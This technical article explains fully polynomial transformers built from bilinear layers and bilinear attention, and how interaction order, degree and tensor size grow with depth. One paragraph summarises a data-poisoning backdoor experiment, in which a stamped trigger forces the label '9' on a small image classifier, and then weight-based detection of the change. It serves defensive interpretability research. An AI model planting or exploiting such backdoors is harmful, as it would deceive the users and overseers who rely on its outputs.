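# Interaction order and tensor size in fully polynomial deep transformers

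## What it means for a transformer to be a polynomial

A polynomial transformer has the layout of an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, but computes its output scores using only addition and multiplication. Each score is therefore a polynomial in the inputs, which is a sum of terms like $5x_1x_2$ or $-2x_2^2$. Each term is a fixed coefficient times a product of inputs, and the network's weights determine the coefficients. These networks interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computation a trained network carries out, because polynomials allow exact algebra.

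An ordinary transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers. The model keeps one vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds its result to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Attention layers and MLP layers alternate along this stream. An attention layer moves information between positions. It scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other, converts the scores into weights, and adds to each position a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it draws on. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token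 that could come next.

### Why softmax and ReLU block a single formula

Any number of consecutive linear layers can be replaced by a single one. If one layer computes $W_1x$ and the next multiplies the result by $W_2$, the matrix $W_2W_1$ gives the same output. But linear layers alone can only compute linear functions, so real networks put nonlinearities between them, and the usual choices prevent the weight matrices from being multiplied together this way.

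The most familiar nonlinearity in MLPs is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, only the rows of $W_1$ that give a positive result affect the output, and which rows do so depends on $x$. For any one set of these rows, a single matrix gives the right output, but a layer with 1,000 hidden units has up to $2^{1000}$ possible sets. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the problem as circular. The hidden vector can be written as $m(x) \odot W_1x$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $m(x)$ has a 1 for every unit with a positive result and a 0 for the rest. But in general the only way to find $m(x)$ is to run the layer and compare the values before and after ReLU, so writing the vector this way explains nothing.

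Softmax converts attention scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential is not a polynomial of any finite degree, and the division makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the other positions.

A bilinear layer avoids the problem in the MLP. It computes

$$D\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big),$$

with three weight matrices $L$, $R$ and $D$ and no other nonlinear function. The part that plays the role of $m(x)$ is now $Lx$, which anyone can read off a matrix. Bilinear attention does something similar for the attention pattern, using the elementwise product of two linear score matrices in place of softmax. Compose such pieces and the result is again a polynomial, a closure property that *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) gives as a main reason to prefer polynomials for interpretability.

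### One small polynomial, written three ways

Take a single hidden unit of a bilinear layer with two inputs:

$$y = (x_1 + 2x_2)(3x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2.$$

The right-hand side is the polynomial form. Before anyone collects like terms there are four products, one for each way of picking an input from the left bracket and an input from the right. Their coefficients fit in a 2×2 matrix, with rows for the left bracket and columns for the right:

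$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \sum_{j,k} M_{jk}\,x_j x_k.$$

The −1 and the 6 both multiply $x_1x_2$, so only their sum, 5, affects $y$. Swapping the two brackets changes nothing about the function but turns $M$ into its transpose, with the 6 and the −1 in each other's places. Averaging the two versions removes this accident of bookkeeping:

$$S = \tfrac12(M + M^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

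The averaging discards an antisymmetric matrix with off-diagonal entries ±3.5. Such a matrix contributes zero for every $x$, and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) gives the short proof.

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. A "third-order tensor" has three, and this use of "order" is unrelated to interaction order, discussed below. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) defines contraction as summing over paired indices of two tensors while the remaining indices stay free. Matrix multiplication is a contraction, and so is each of the two sums in the formula for $y$. Symmetrisation means averaging a tensor over all permutations of its input indices. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and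 colleagues, 2026) builds on the classical result that each polynomial of a given degree corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor. Two sets of weights that look very different can have the same symmetrised tensor, in which case they compute the same function.

A layer with several outputs needs one such matrix per output, and stacking the matrices gives a third-order tensor:

$$A_{ijk} = \sum_h D_{ih}\,L_{hj}\,R_{hk}.$$

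For a network with only this layer, $A$ is the full tensor, the array of all coefficients. The right-hand side writes the same array as a tensor network, which is a set of small tensors joined along shared indices. With 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, $A$ has a million entries and the three matrices together have 30,000. An index shared by two small tensors is called a bond, and the number of values it takes is the bond's dimension. Since all three matrices share the index $h$, in a strict drawing they are joined by a small tensor whose entries are 1 where its three indices agree and 0 elsewhere.

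Layers with biases also produce terms of lower degree. If the left bracket becomes $(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1)$, $y$ gains $3x_1 - x_2$, which the 2×2 matrix cannot represent. Adding a constant 1 in front of the input gives the lifted input $(1, x_1, x_2)$. The matrix becomes 3×3, and its new first row and column hold the linear terms as products of an input and the constant.

### Degree and interaction order

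The degree of a term is the number of input factors in it, counting repeats, and the degree of a polynomial is the largest degree among its terms. The interaction order of a term is the number of different inputs in it, so it never exceeds the degree. In $y$, the term $3x_1^2$ has degree 2 and interaction order 1, while $5x_1x_2$ has degree 2 and interaction order 2. The constant in a lifted input doesn't count towards either number. An analyst who discards "high-order terms" has to say which of the two is meant. For example, discarding terms of degree 4 removes both $x_1^4$ and $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but discarding terms of interaction order 4 keeps $x_1^4$, because it involves only one input.

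Interaction order also depends on what one counts as an input. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two features of the same token. The term $5x_1x_2$ is then an interaction between two features but involves only one token. Even among features the number moves with the choice of coordinates. Rotate the axes of the example to line up with the eigenvectors of $S$ and the function becomes, to two decimals,

$$y = 4.04\,a^2 - 3.04\,b^2,$$

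where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The cross term has gone, every term now has interaction order 1, and the degree is still 2. A claim that a network has "only pairwise interactions" is thus a claim about a network together with a set of features, while a claim about its degree holds in any linear coordinates.

### What exact analysis promises

Most interpretability work runs a model on a collection of texts or images and records what happens inside. The conclusions hold for that collection and may also hold for similar inputs. Conclusions drawn from a polynomial's coefficients hold for every input. For example, the formula for $y$ is enough to prove that flipping the sign of both inputs leaves the output unchanged and that doubling both multiplies it by four.

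Backdoors show why this might matter. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small bilinear image classifier on house-number digits, with a black diamond stamped on 10% of the training images and all of those labelled "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. Comparing outputs on clean images before and after the attack barely revealed it, and testing on stamped images requires already knowing about the stamp. The researchers used only the weights to detect that the function had changed and for which digit. Finding the trigger would be a further step.

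There is some evidence that the whole network has to be polynomial to get the benefit. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a text classifier that is polynomial throughout, and an ablation that replaces only its bilinear feed-forward part with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Accuracy hardly changed (77.1%, against 79.0%), but the explanations got worse. They came from integrated gradients, which divides a model's score among the input words by adding up gradients along a path to the input, so the shares should sum to the score. A finite calculation gives the exact shares for the polynomial. For the GELU version, using 256 steps along the path left a median gap of 0.004 between the sum and the score, and a largest gap of 6. Agreement with human annotators about which words mattered also fell from 0.53 to 0.46. This is only one ablation on one classifier, but it isolates the relevant variable.

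The polynomial exactly describes the function from input to logits, but not any final softmax that turns the logits into probabilities. It covers all possible inputs, including those that never occur in practice, so a large coefficient may belong to a combination of features that no real text contains. A list of a billion coefficients is also no easier to understand than the original weights, even if every coefficient is correct.

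Even getting the list is usually out of the question, because composing layers multiplies their degrees. If a second layer squares $y$, the result is

$$9x_1^4 + 30x_1^3x_2 + 13x_1^2x_2^2 - 20x_1x_2^3 + 4x_2^4,$$

of degree 4, and ten quadratic layers in a row reach degree 1,024. The full tensor has one input index for every unit of degree, so its size grows exponentially with the degree, while the number of weights only grows in proportion to the number of layers. Everything difficult about analysing deep polynomial networks comes from this mismatch between a small generating set of weights and an enormous table of coefficients.

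### From one layer to whole transformers

Bilinear layers existed well before anyone proposed them for interpretability. Shazeer reported in 2020 that they do at least as well per parameter as standard ReLU or GELU layers in a transformer, though Sharkey cautions that the models had only about 120 million parameters. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote out small transformers as sums over paths from input to output. They left out the MLPs, which hold around two thirds of the parameters in a standard model, because no one could linearise them. Sharkey pointed out in 2023 that a bilinear layer, which has no activation function, can be written as a third-order tensor, and used this to extend the expansion to a one-layer transformer with both attention and an MLP. The MLP's contribution splits into terms according to whether a token's vector reaches the left matrix, the right matrix, both or neither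 through an attention head.

The note also explains why this makes a layer easier to analyze. If the input is a sum of features, the output of a bilinear layer is a sum over pairs of features, so each pair can be studied separately and the results added. In a standard MLP, the effect of one feature depends on all the others together, in a way that no such sum captures. However, the expansion keeps softmax attention, so its formula contains attention patterns that must be recomputed for each input, and it is not a polynomial in the tokens. It also covers only one layer; Sharkey leaves the deeper cases to the reader as "lengthy exercises".

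Pearce and colleagues (ICLR 2025) applied the existing notation for a single bilinear layer to trained image and language models and found readable structure in their weights. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) then stacked bilinear layers into χ-nets and treated the whole stack as one tensor network, still without attention.

Work on attention followed in 2026, when Riggs trained language models of about 500 million parameters for *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. The variant with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed roughly 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. After several caveats, Riggs estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better, and one normalisation step in these models is not polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a transformer's weights to compare it at different points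 in training, but their model was far smaller, with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters. For now, the polynomial-style models shown to be competitive are not the ones that have been analysed as a whole. A reader's comment under Riggs's post mentions related, unpublished work from 2022 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. As Riggs understands it, the group split ordinary networks into terms of different order and ran into an exponential number of them.

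Researchers have several ways of living with that number:

- Keep the full tensor as a tensor network and compute with the pieces. A Gram recursion, for instance, finds the inner product of two full tensors layer by layer without writing out either.
- Truncate by rank, discarding the least important directions of each bond.
- Truncate by order, discarding every term above a chosen degree or a chosen interaction order.
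- Analyse one layer at a time, which keeps the degree low and leaves out interactions that form across layers.
- Analyse one input at a time. *TensorLens* (2026) does this for ordinary transformers, rewriting the model as a linear operator whose tensor changes with the input.

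## Building a transformer from polynomial operations only

A transformer's embedding and unembedding are matrix multiplications, so they need no change. That leaves the MLP, the attention pattern, the residual connection and the normalisation steps that keep activations at a stable size. The MLP needs the smallest change, and normalisation is the hardest to adapt.

### The MLP: from SwiGLU to a bilinear layer

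Several recent language models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, have already moved from the plain ReLU MLP to something close to a bilinear layer, as Riggs points out in a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1b parameter models*. Their MLPs use SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear projections of the input after passing one of them through a smooth function called swish:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = D\big(\mathrm{swish}(Lx) \odot Rx\big), \qquad \mathrm{swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-\beta z}}.$$

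Removing swish leaves the bilinear layer $D(Lx \odot Rx)$. Lowering the swish parameter $\beta$ to 0 continuously turns the layer with swish into the bilinear one. Most models use $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$, swish reduces to $z/2$, and $D$ can absorb the factor of one half.

Pearce and colleagues used this path to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens of fine-tuning, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that got the same extra training with its gate unchanged. They tried only one schedule, and the gap was still shrinking when they stopped. The converted model keeps its softmax attention, so only its MLPs are polynomial.

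Biases add lower-degree terms to a bilinear layer. Without them, the layer has only quadratic terms and must use those to approximate any linear relation. Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out biases did no harm in most of their tasks, but biases helped a lot in a toy image task that depended on a learned threshold.

Evidence on how removing the gate affects performance goes back to Shazeer's 2020 comparison, which trained several MLP variants to fill in missing spans of web text. The bilinear layer did better than the original gated layer, whose gate is a sigmoid, and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues got a similar result with six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. After the same number of epochs, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% fewer epochs to match the bilinear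 model. With equal training time, the difference nearly vanished (1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear layer runs faster. Training time is the fairer measure when there is plenty of data, but the 6% difference in epochs matters when the dataset is fixed.

### Attention: from softmax to a product of scores

For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, an attention head computes the score $s_{ij} = (Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)$. The simplest polynomial replacement for softmax squares each score and uses $s_{ij}^2$ as the weight. Bilinear attention gives the head two independent pairs of query and key matrices and multiplies their scores:

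$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big[(Q_1x_i)\cdot(K_1x_j)\big]\big[(Q_2x_i)\cdot(K_2x_j)\big]\,OVx_j .$$

$V$ extracts the information to move and $O$ writes it back into the residual stream. Setting $Q_1 = Q_2$ and $K_1 = K_2$ recovers squared attention. The product of two different scores can be negative, unlike a squared score, so a bilinear head can subtract information as well as add it.

Polynomial attention can keep the standard causal mask and rotary position embeddings. The causal mask stops a position from drawing on later ones by restricting the sum to $j \le i$. This is equivalent to multiplying the masked weights by zero, so the expression remains a polynomial. Rotary position embeddings rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a given pair of positions, the rotation is a fixed matrix, so the score is still quadratic in the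 tokens' vectors, although its coefficients depend on the distance $i - j$.

Each of the two scores contributes one factor of $x_i$ and one of $x_j$, and the value contributes another factor of $x_j$, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues treat bilinear attention as a polynomial of degree 5. If tokens are the inputs, the interaction order is at most two, however long the text, because each term involves only $x_i$ and $x_j$. A single term can contain up to five different inputs if features are counted instead.

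The paper's own model also has biases on the queries and keys, but not on the values. These biases add terms of every degree from 1 to 4. In the degree-1 term, biases replace all four query and key factors, so the weight depends only on the distance between the two positions.

Removing softmax also removes competition between keys. In ordinary attention, a new token with a high score takes weight away from the others. In bilinear attention, the weight on $x_j$ depends only on $x_i$, $x_j$ and their distance. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) uses this difference to separate the two kinds of attention. In its simple statistical model of language, polynomial statistics only pool the context. Softmax is the lowest-order rule that satisfies Luce's axiom, a principle from choice theory that the odds between two options don't depend on which other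 options are available. This result concerns one model of language, so it doesn't show that a stack of bilinear heads can't learn to select from the context. Riggs does report denser attention patterns with the bilinear version, and expects the two kinds of attention to differ more than the two kinds of MLP.

### The residual connection as part of the tensor

For a quadratic layer, the residual connection adds a linear term to quadratic ones, and the lifted input lets a single tensor hold both. Take the polynomial $3x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2$ from the previous section and add $x_1$ to it. With the lifted input $\tilde{x} = (1, x_1, x_2)$,

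$$x_1 + 3x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2 = \tilde{x}^\top \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 3 & 2.5 \\ 0 & 2.5 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \tilde{x}.$$

The two entries of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the first row and column represent the residual connection, written as $1 \cdot x_1$. A layer with $d$ outputs needs one such matrix per output, plus one more that computes $1 \cdot 1$ so that the next layer also receives a constant.

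The factored form can also absorb the residual by adding $d$ hidden units to the bilinear layer. For unit $i$, the left bracket equals the constant, the right bracket equals $x_i$, and $D$ maps their product to output $i$. The extra units are only for the analysis, and the network can run without them. In an attention layer, the same method multiplies $x_i$ by four constants to bring it up to five factors.

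### Normalisation is the hard part

Most current transformers apply RMSNorm before each layer. It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\rho(x)}, \qquad \rho(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The output never grows beyond a fixed length, however large $x$ becomes. A polynomial that stays bounded for all inputs must be constant, so RMSNorm isn't one.

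Polynomial layers need normalisation, or something like it, more than ordinary layers do. Doubling the input doubles the output of a ReLU layer without biases, but it multiplies the output of a bilinear layer by 4 and that of bilinear attention by 32. Riggs notes that neither bilinear layers nor SwiGLU has a global Lipschitz constant, which is a single bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes. He therefore warns that results from fine-tuning normalisation out of models with ordinary MLPs may not carry over to bilinear or SwiGLU layers.

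Dooms and colleagues normalised their image classifiers with a variant of batch normalisation that divides by a single average size. After training, that average is a fixed number, which they multiplied into a neighbouring weight matrix, so the finished network is exactly polynomial. But one fixed number can't correct for differences between inputs. An activation vector twice as long as the average still produces a bilinear layer output four times too large. Their networks stayed within about two percentage points of a ReLU baseline's accuracy, but had at most four bilinear layers and no attention, so the experiments don't show whether a fixed average can stabilise a deep transformer.

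Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues left normalisation out of both layers of their small language model and applied it once, just before the unembedding. They divided every final hidden vector in the sequence by $s$, the root-mean-square size of the first token's final hidden vector. Because of the causal mask, $s$ depends only on the first token, so with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens it can take at most 4,096 values, which can all be listed. For any given first token, the logits are exactly a polynomial divided by a known constant. Whatever the first token is, $s$ is positive and the same for every logit, so it changes how confident the final softmax is but not which next token ranks highest. This suits exact analysis, but it doesn't control activations inside the network, and they tested it with only two layers.

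The polynomial text classifier in *Reading Why* has no LayerNorm or other normalisation and still trains well. Replacing its attention with softmax attention under the same conditions lowered accuracy from 79% to 66%. According to the paper, this doesn't show that softmax is worse, because the softmax variant trains poorly without LayerNorm and nobody tuned the learning rate for it.

### Is RMSNorm secretly a tensor network?

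In the comments under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs writes that RMSNorm "can be treated as a tensor network as well" and refers to a forthcoming explanation. His later post repeats the claim without a derivation. Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the boundedness argument above, but a weaker version holds for MLPs.

Let $B$ be a bilinear layer without biases. Scaling its input by $1/\rho$ scales its output by $1/\rho^2$, so

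$$x + B\!\left(\frac{x}{\rho(x)}\right) = \frac{\rho(x)^2\,x + B(x)}{\rho(x)^2}.$$

The square root disappears because $\rho(x)^2$ is itself a quadratic polynomial. The numerator and denominator are both polynomials, so each can be written as a tensor network, and the same step works for later layers. Normalisation raises the numerator's degree from 2 to 3 for one layer, and from $2^L$ to $3^L$ for $L$ layers. The analyst must also keep track of the denominator. Biases bring the square root back, because they produce terms divided by $\rho$ rather than $\rho^2$.

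Attention also breaks this approach. If every token's vector passes through RMSNorm first, the term for positions $i$ and $j$ has $\rho(x_i)^2\rho(x_j)^3$ in its denominator. The odd power brings back a square root, and $\rho(x_j)^3$ differs for each earlier token, so it can't be factored out of the sum over $j$. Riggs may have a different construction in mind, but on this reading, exact algebra still works for a stack of MLPs with RMSNorm, at a higher degree, and does not work for a transformer with RMSNorm.

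Riggs's trained models also normalise the queries and keys, and he agrees that this step is not a tensor network. Each product of two scores is then also divided by the lengths of two queries and two keys. Such a model has no finite table of coefficients, so any result that assumes one is an approximation. Riggs answers that compositionality is "on a spectrum" and that only a small part of the model is affected. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand most of the computation, but it isn't enough for a claim that has to hold for every input.

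### What the replacements cost in training

Riggs's experiment, the source of the 4% figure in the previous section, is still the main evidence on how much more training polynomial layers need at a realistic model size. He started from an older version of modded-nanoGPT, a heavily optimised public training script, and trained four 500-million-parameter models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each model used a different combination of MLP (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). He compared how many batches each needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

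Switching the MLP made almost no difference, so nearly all of the 4% came from switching the attention. Riggs's own range, from 15% worse to 10% better, is much wider than that single figure for several reasons:

- Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which made those models about 10% larger. Riggs tried differential attention, a published design, as a fairer baseline, but it did so badly (100% worse) that he suspects a bug or a scaling problem.
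- Softmax attention ran much faster in practice because it has an optimised GPU kernel and the bilinear version didn't. Riggs counted the two as equally fast per step.
- Earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small came out much worse for the polynomial variants. Riggs doesn't take the improvement at 500 million parameters as a sign that they scale better. He thinks the script's settings are overfitted to softmax attention at the smaller size.
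- He chose almost the simplest polynomial attention available, and better variants may exist.

One model per combination is also too few to show how much of a 4% gap is due to chance. Tuning could easily affect a gap this small more than the architecture does, as the softmax run in *Reading Why* shows. And because the queries and keys are normalised, the 4% gap is for a nearly polynomial model. The gap for an exactly polynomial model of this size is unknown.

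Riggs did not measure scaling laws by training models of increasing size, so his results don't show whether the gap widens with scale. In a later post, he calls these models "conservatively 90% as efficient" as a normal transformer, but reports no new training runs. No independent replication at this scale seems to have appeared. Pearce and colleagues trained models of 162 and 335 million parameters on the same web text, but they replaced only the MLPs with bilinear ones, and that half of the replacement was already known to add little to the gap.

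### Linear cost and limited rank

Bilinear attention does have one computational advantage. Softmax needs the complete row of scores for each query before it can normalise any of them, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A product of two dot products can be rearranged to avoid this:

$$(q_1\cdot k_1)(q_2\cdot k_2) = (q_1\otimes q_2)\cdot(k_1\otimes k_2),$$

where $\otimes$ lists every product of an entry from the first vector and an entry from the second. For example, take $q_1 = (1,2)$, $k_1 = (3,1)$, $q_2 = (2,1)$ and $k_2 = (1,2)$. The two scores are 5 and 4, with product 20. The combined vectors are $(2,1,4,2)$ and $(3,6,1,2)$, and their dot product is also 20.

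Doing this for every position at once gives the Khatri-Rao identity. If $\circledast$ applies $\otimes$ row by row, the whole attention pattern is

$$(q_1k_1^\top)\odot(q_2k_2^\top) = (q_1\circledast q_2)(k_1\circledast k_2)^\top = \tilde{Q}\tilde{K}^\top,$$

where $q_1$, $k_1$ and the others are now matrices with one row per position. The head's output is $\tilde{Q}\tilde{K}^\top v$, and the order of multiplication is free. Computing $\tilde{K}^\top v$ first avoids ever forming the table of all position pairs. With a causal mask, the same idea becomes a running sum over the tokens so far. For $n$ positions and head dimension $d_h$, the cost falls from the order of $n^2d_h$ to the order of $nd_h^3$.

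The second figure is smaller only when $n > d_h^2$. With a head dimension of 128, that requires more than 16,384 tokens (Riggs's post mistakenly gives 1,600 at one point). At a million tokens, the second figure is about 60 times smaller. The small model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has 512 positions and heads of dimension 32, which puts it below its threshold of 1,024, so the ordinary method is better for it.

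The trade-off gets much worse at higher powers. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) states that an exact score of degree $p$ needs on the order of $d^p$ features, too many for practical models. It describes an existing model, BASED, that stops at degree 2, compresses queries and keys before expanding them, and adds sliding-window attention for nearby tokens.

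The identity also limits what a head can express. $\tilde{Q}$ and $\tilde{K}$ have $d_h^2$ columns, so the attention pattern before masking has rank at most $d_h^2$, while a softmax pattern can have full rank $n$. Plain squaring has a lower limit, $d_h(d_h+1)/2$, because many of its combined features are duplicates. For a head dimension of 128, the two limits are 16,384 and 8,256. The bilinear limit restricts the pattern only when $n$ exceeds $d_h^2$, which is also when the linear-time method starts to save compute. Riggs's training runs measured loss, not long-range recall, so they provide little evidence of how much the lower rank would hurt a language model's performance on very long texts.

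## Counting the degree and the size of the full tensor

Composing two polynomials multiplies their degrees. Suppose the first layer has degree $n$ and its outputs feed into a second layer of degree $m$. Each term of the second layer is a product of at most $m$ factors, and each factor is a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the original inputs. Multiplying out the product gives terms with at most $mn$ input factors. For example, $u^2v$ has degree 3, and if $u$ and $v$ are both quadratic in $x$, it becomes a polynomial of degree 6 in $x$.

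The degree falls short of $mn$ only if the highest terms cancel. For example, with $u = x^2 + x$ and $v = x^2$, the quadratic $u^2 - v^2$ equals $2x^3 + x^2$, which has degree 3 instead of 4. Such cancellation requires an exact relation between the weights, so in practice the degree is $mn$. Residual connections and biases add only terms of lower degree, so they don't change this.

A bilinear MLP has degree 2 and bilinear attention has degree 5, so a block containing one of each has degree 10. Linear attention uses a single score matrix in place of a product of two. It has degree 3, with one factor each from the query, the key and the value, and a block that pairs it with a bilinear MLP has degree 6. The degrees after $L$ layers or blocks are:

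| $L$ | Bilinear MLPs only ($2^L$) | Bilinear attention only ($5^L$) | Linear attention + bilinear MLP ($6^L$) | Bilinear attention + bilinear MLP ($10^L$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 36 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 216 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 244,140,625 | 2,176,782,336 | $10^{12}$ |

### From degree to number of coefficients

For a network of degree $n$ with $d$ inputs and $K$ outputs, the full tensor has $K(d+1)^n$ entries, because each of its $n$ input indices runs over the $d$ inputs and the constant 1. After symmetrisation, the number of distinct coefficients per output is the number of ways to choose $n$ items from $d+1$, with repeats allowed and order ignored:

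$$\binom{d+n}{n}.$$

With two inputs and degree 2 this gives 6, for the terms $1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2^2$, while the 3×3 matrix of the lifted input has 9 entries. For an input vector of width 256, the counts per output are:

| Degree | Smallest network of this degree | Entries | Distinct coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one bilinear layer | 66,049 | 33,153 |
| 4 | two bilinear layers | 4,362,470,401 | 186,043,585 |
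| 10 | one block with bilinear attention | about $10^{24}$ | about $4\times10^{17}$ |
| 100 | two such blocks | about $10^{241}$ | about $3\times10^{90}$ |

At four bytes per number, the distinct coefficients of two bilinear layers with 256 outputs take up about 190 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but possible to store. One block with attention takes more than an exabyte for a single output. Symmetry reduces the number of coefficients by a factor of nearly $n!$ while $n$ is small compared with $d$, but this doesn't come close to cancelling the exponential growth.

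The number of weights grows only with the logarithm of the degree. A bilinear layer of width 256 with 1,024 hidden units has 786,432 weights, and a bilinear attention layer of the same width has 393,216. Twelve blocks, each with one layer of each type, have about 14 million weights and compute a polynomial of degree $10^{12}$.

The table above treats the network as if it read a single token. With $T$ token positions, $d$ becomes $Td$. The small language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has 512 positions and width 256, so it has 131,072 inputs. An unrestricted polynomial of degree 5 in that many inputs has about $3\times10^{23}$ coefficients. The model's two attention layers have 788,480 weights and a combined degree of 25, and an unrestricted polynomial of that degree in the same inputs has about $6\times10^{102}$ coefficients.

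Most of those coefficients must be zero, because one attention layer without biases takes two factors of each term from token $i$ and the other three from a single token $j \le i$. At the last of 512 positions, about $5\times10^{13}$ coefficients can be nonzero, which is several billion times fewer than the unrestricted count for degree 5 but still far too many to read.

### Counting the terms in a residual stack

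Instead of counting coefficients, one can count the separate products of layers that a residual network adds together. Write a bilinear layer as $B(u,v) = D(Lu \odot Rv)$, so that a residual layer computes $x + B_1(x,x)$, a sum of two terms. Passing this sum through another residual layer gives six:

$$x + B_1(x,x) + B_2(x,x) + B_2\big(x, B_1(x,x)\big) + B_2\big(B_1(x,x), x\big) + B_2\big(B_1(x,x), B_1(x,x)\big).$$

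A polynomial $p(t)$ can keep track of this, with the coefficient of $t^k$ equal to the number of terms of degree $k$. Before any layer there is only $x$, so $p(t) = t$. Each layer keeps what it received and adds one product for every ordered pair of terms, which gives the rule

$$p(t) \to p(t) + p(t)^2.$$

The first two steps produce $t + t^2$ and $t + 2t^2 + 2t^3 + t^4$. After three layers, the terms are spread over the degrees as follows:

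| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Setting $t = 1$ gives the totals for one to four layers: 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The number of digits roughly doubles with each added layer, and at twelve layers the total is about $10^{834}$. Some terms are mirror images, such as $B_2(x, B_1(x,x))$ and $B_2(B_1(x,x), x)$, which become equal once $B_2$ is symmetrised. Counting each such pair once lowers the totals to 2, 5, 20 and 230, which still grow in the same way.

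The middle degrees have the most terms. In the three-layer network, 27 of the 42 terms have degree 4, 5 or 6, and only one has degree 8. Each added layer adds just one term of degree 2, and at any fixed degree the count grows only polynomially with depth, which makes truncation by order worth considering. A term of degree 8 can be negligible or can dominate the output, depending on the weights, so these counts don't measure how much each degree contributes.

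### Why degree overstates complexity for tokens

A term of high degree may involve few tokens, because the same token can supply many of its factors. In one bilinear attention layer, five factors come from two tokens. Each further layer multiplies two copies of the vector at position $i$ with three copies of the vector at position $j$. If a term in each copy can involve up to $N$ tokens besides the one at its own position, a term in the product can involve up to $5N + 1$ tokens besides the one at position $i$, with $N$ from each copy and one from position $j$. Starting from $N = 0$ and counting the position's own token, the maximum interaction order in tokens is 2, 7 and 32 for one, two and three layers, while the degree is 5, 25 and 125.

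For linear attention, *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding count as $(3^L-1)/2$ tokens besides the one at the output position, which is about half the degree. In both cases the interaction order also can't exceed $T$, the number of positions.

A larger reduction comes from the fact that tokens are discrete. The network's real input at each position is a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the token that is present and 0 for the rest. The embedding is linear, so the network is a polynomial of the same degree in these entries. Let $x_v$ be the entry for token $v$ at some position. Since $x_v$ is either 0 or 1, $x_v^2 = x_v$, and all higher powers collapse in the same way. Two different tokens can't occupy one position, so $x_ux_v = 0$ whenever $u \ne v$. If the two inputs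 of the earlier example are entries for two tokens at the same position, then

$$3x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2 = 3x_1 - 2x_2 .$$

After these simplifications, every term has at most one factor per position, so a network that reads $T$ tokens reduces to a polynomial of degree at most $T$, however deep it is.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer of 64 hidden units on addition modulo 113. The input is a pair of numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112, each given as a one-hot vector, and the network has to predict the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 113. The score for each of the 113 possible answers depends only on the input pair, and there are 113 × 113 pairs, so a table of 113 × 113 × 113 = 1,442,897 numbers holds the whole function. A network of twelve blocks and degree $10^{12}$ would reduce to a table of the same size. Without the reduction, one bilinear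 layer has 25,878 distinct coefficients per output, about twice the number of possible inputs (12,769), and two layers have over 113 million per output.

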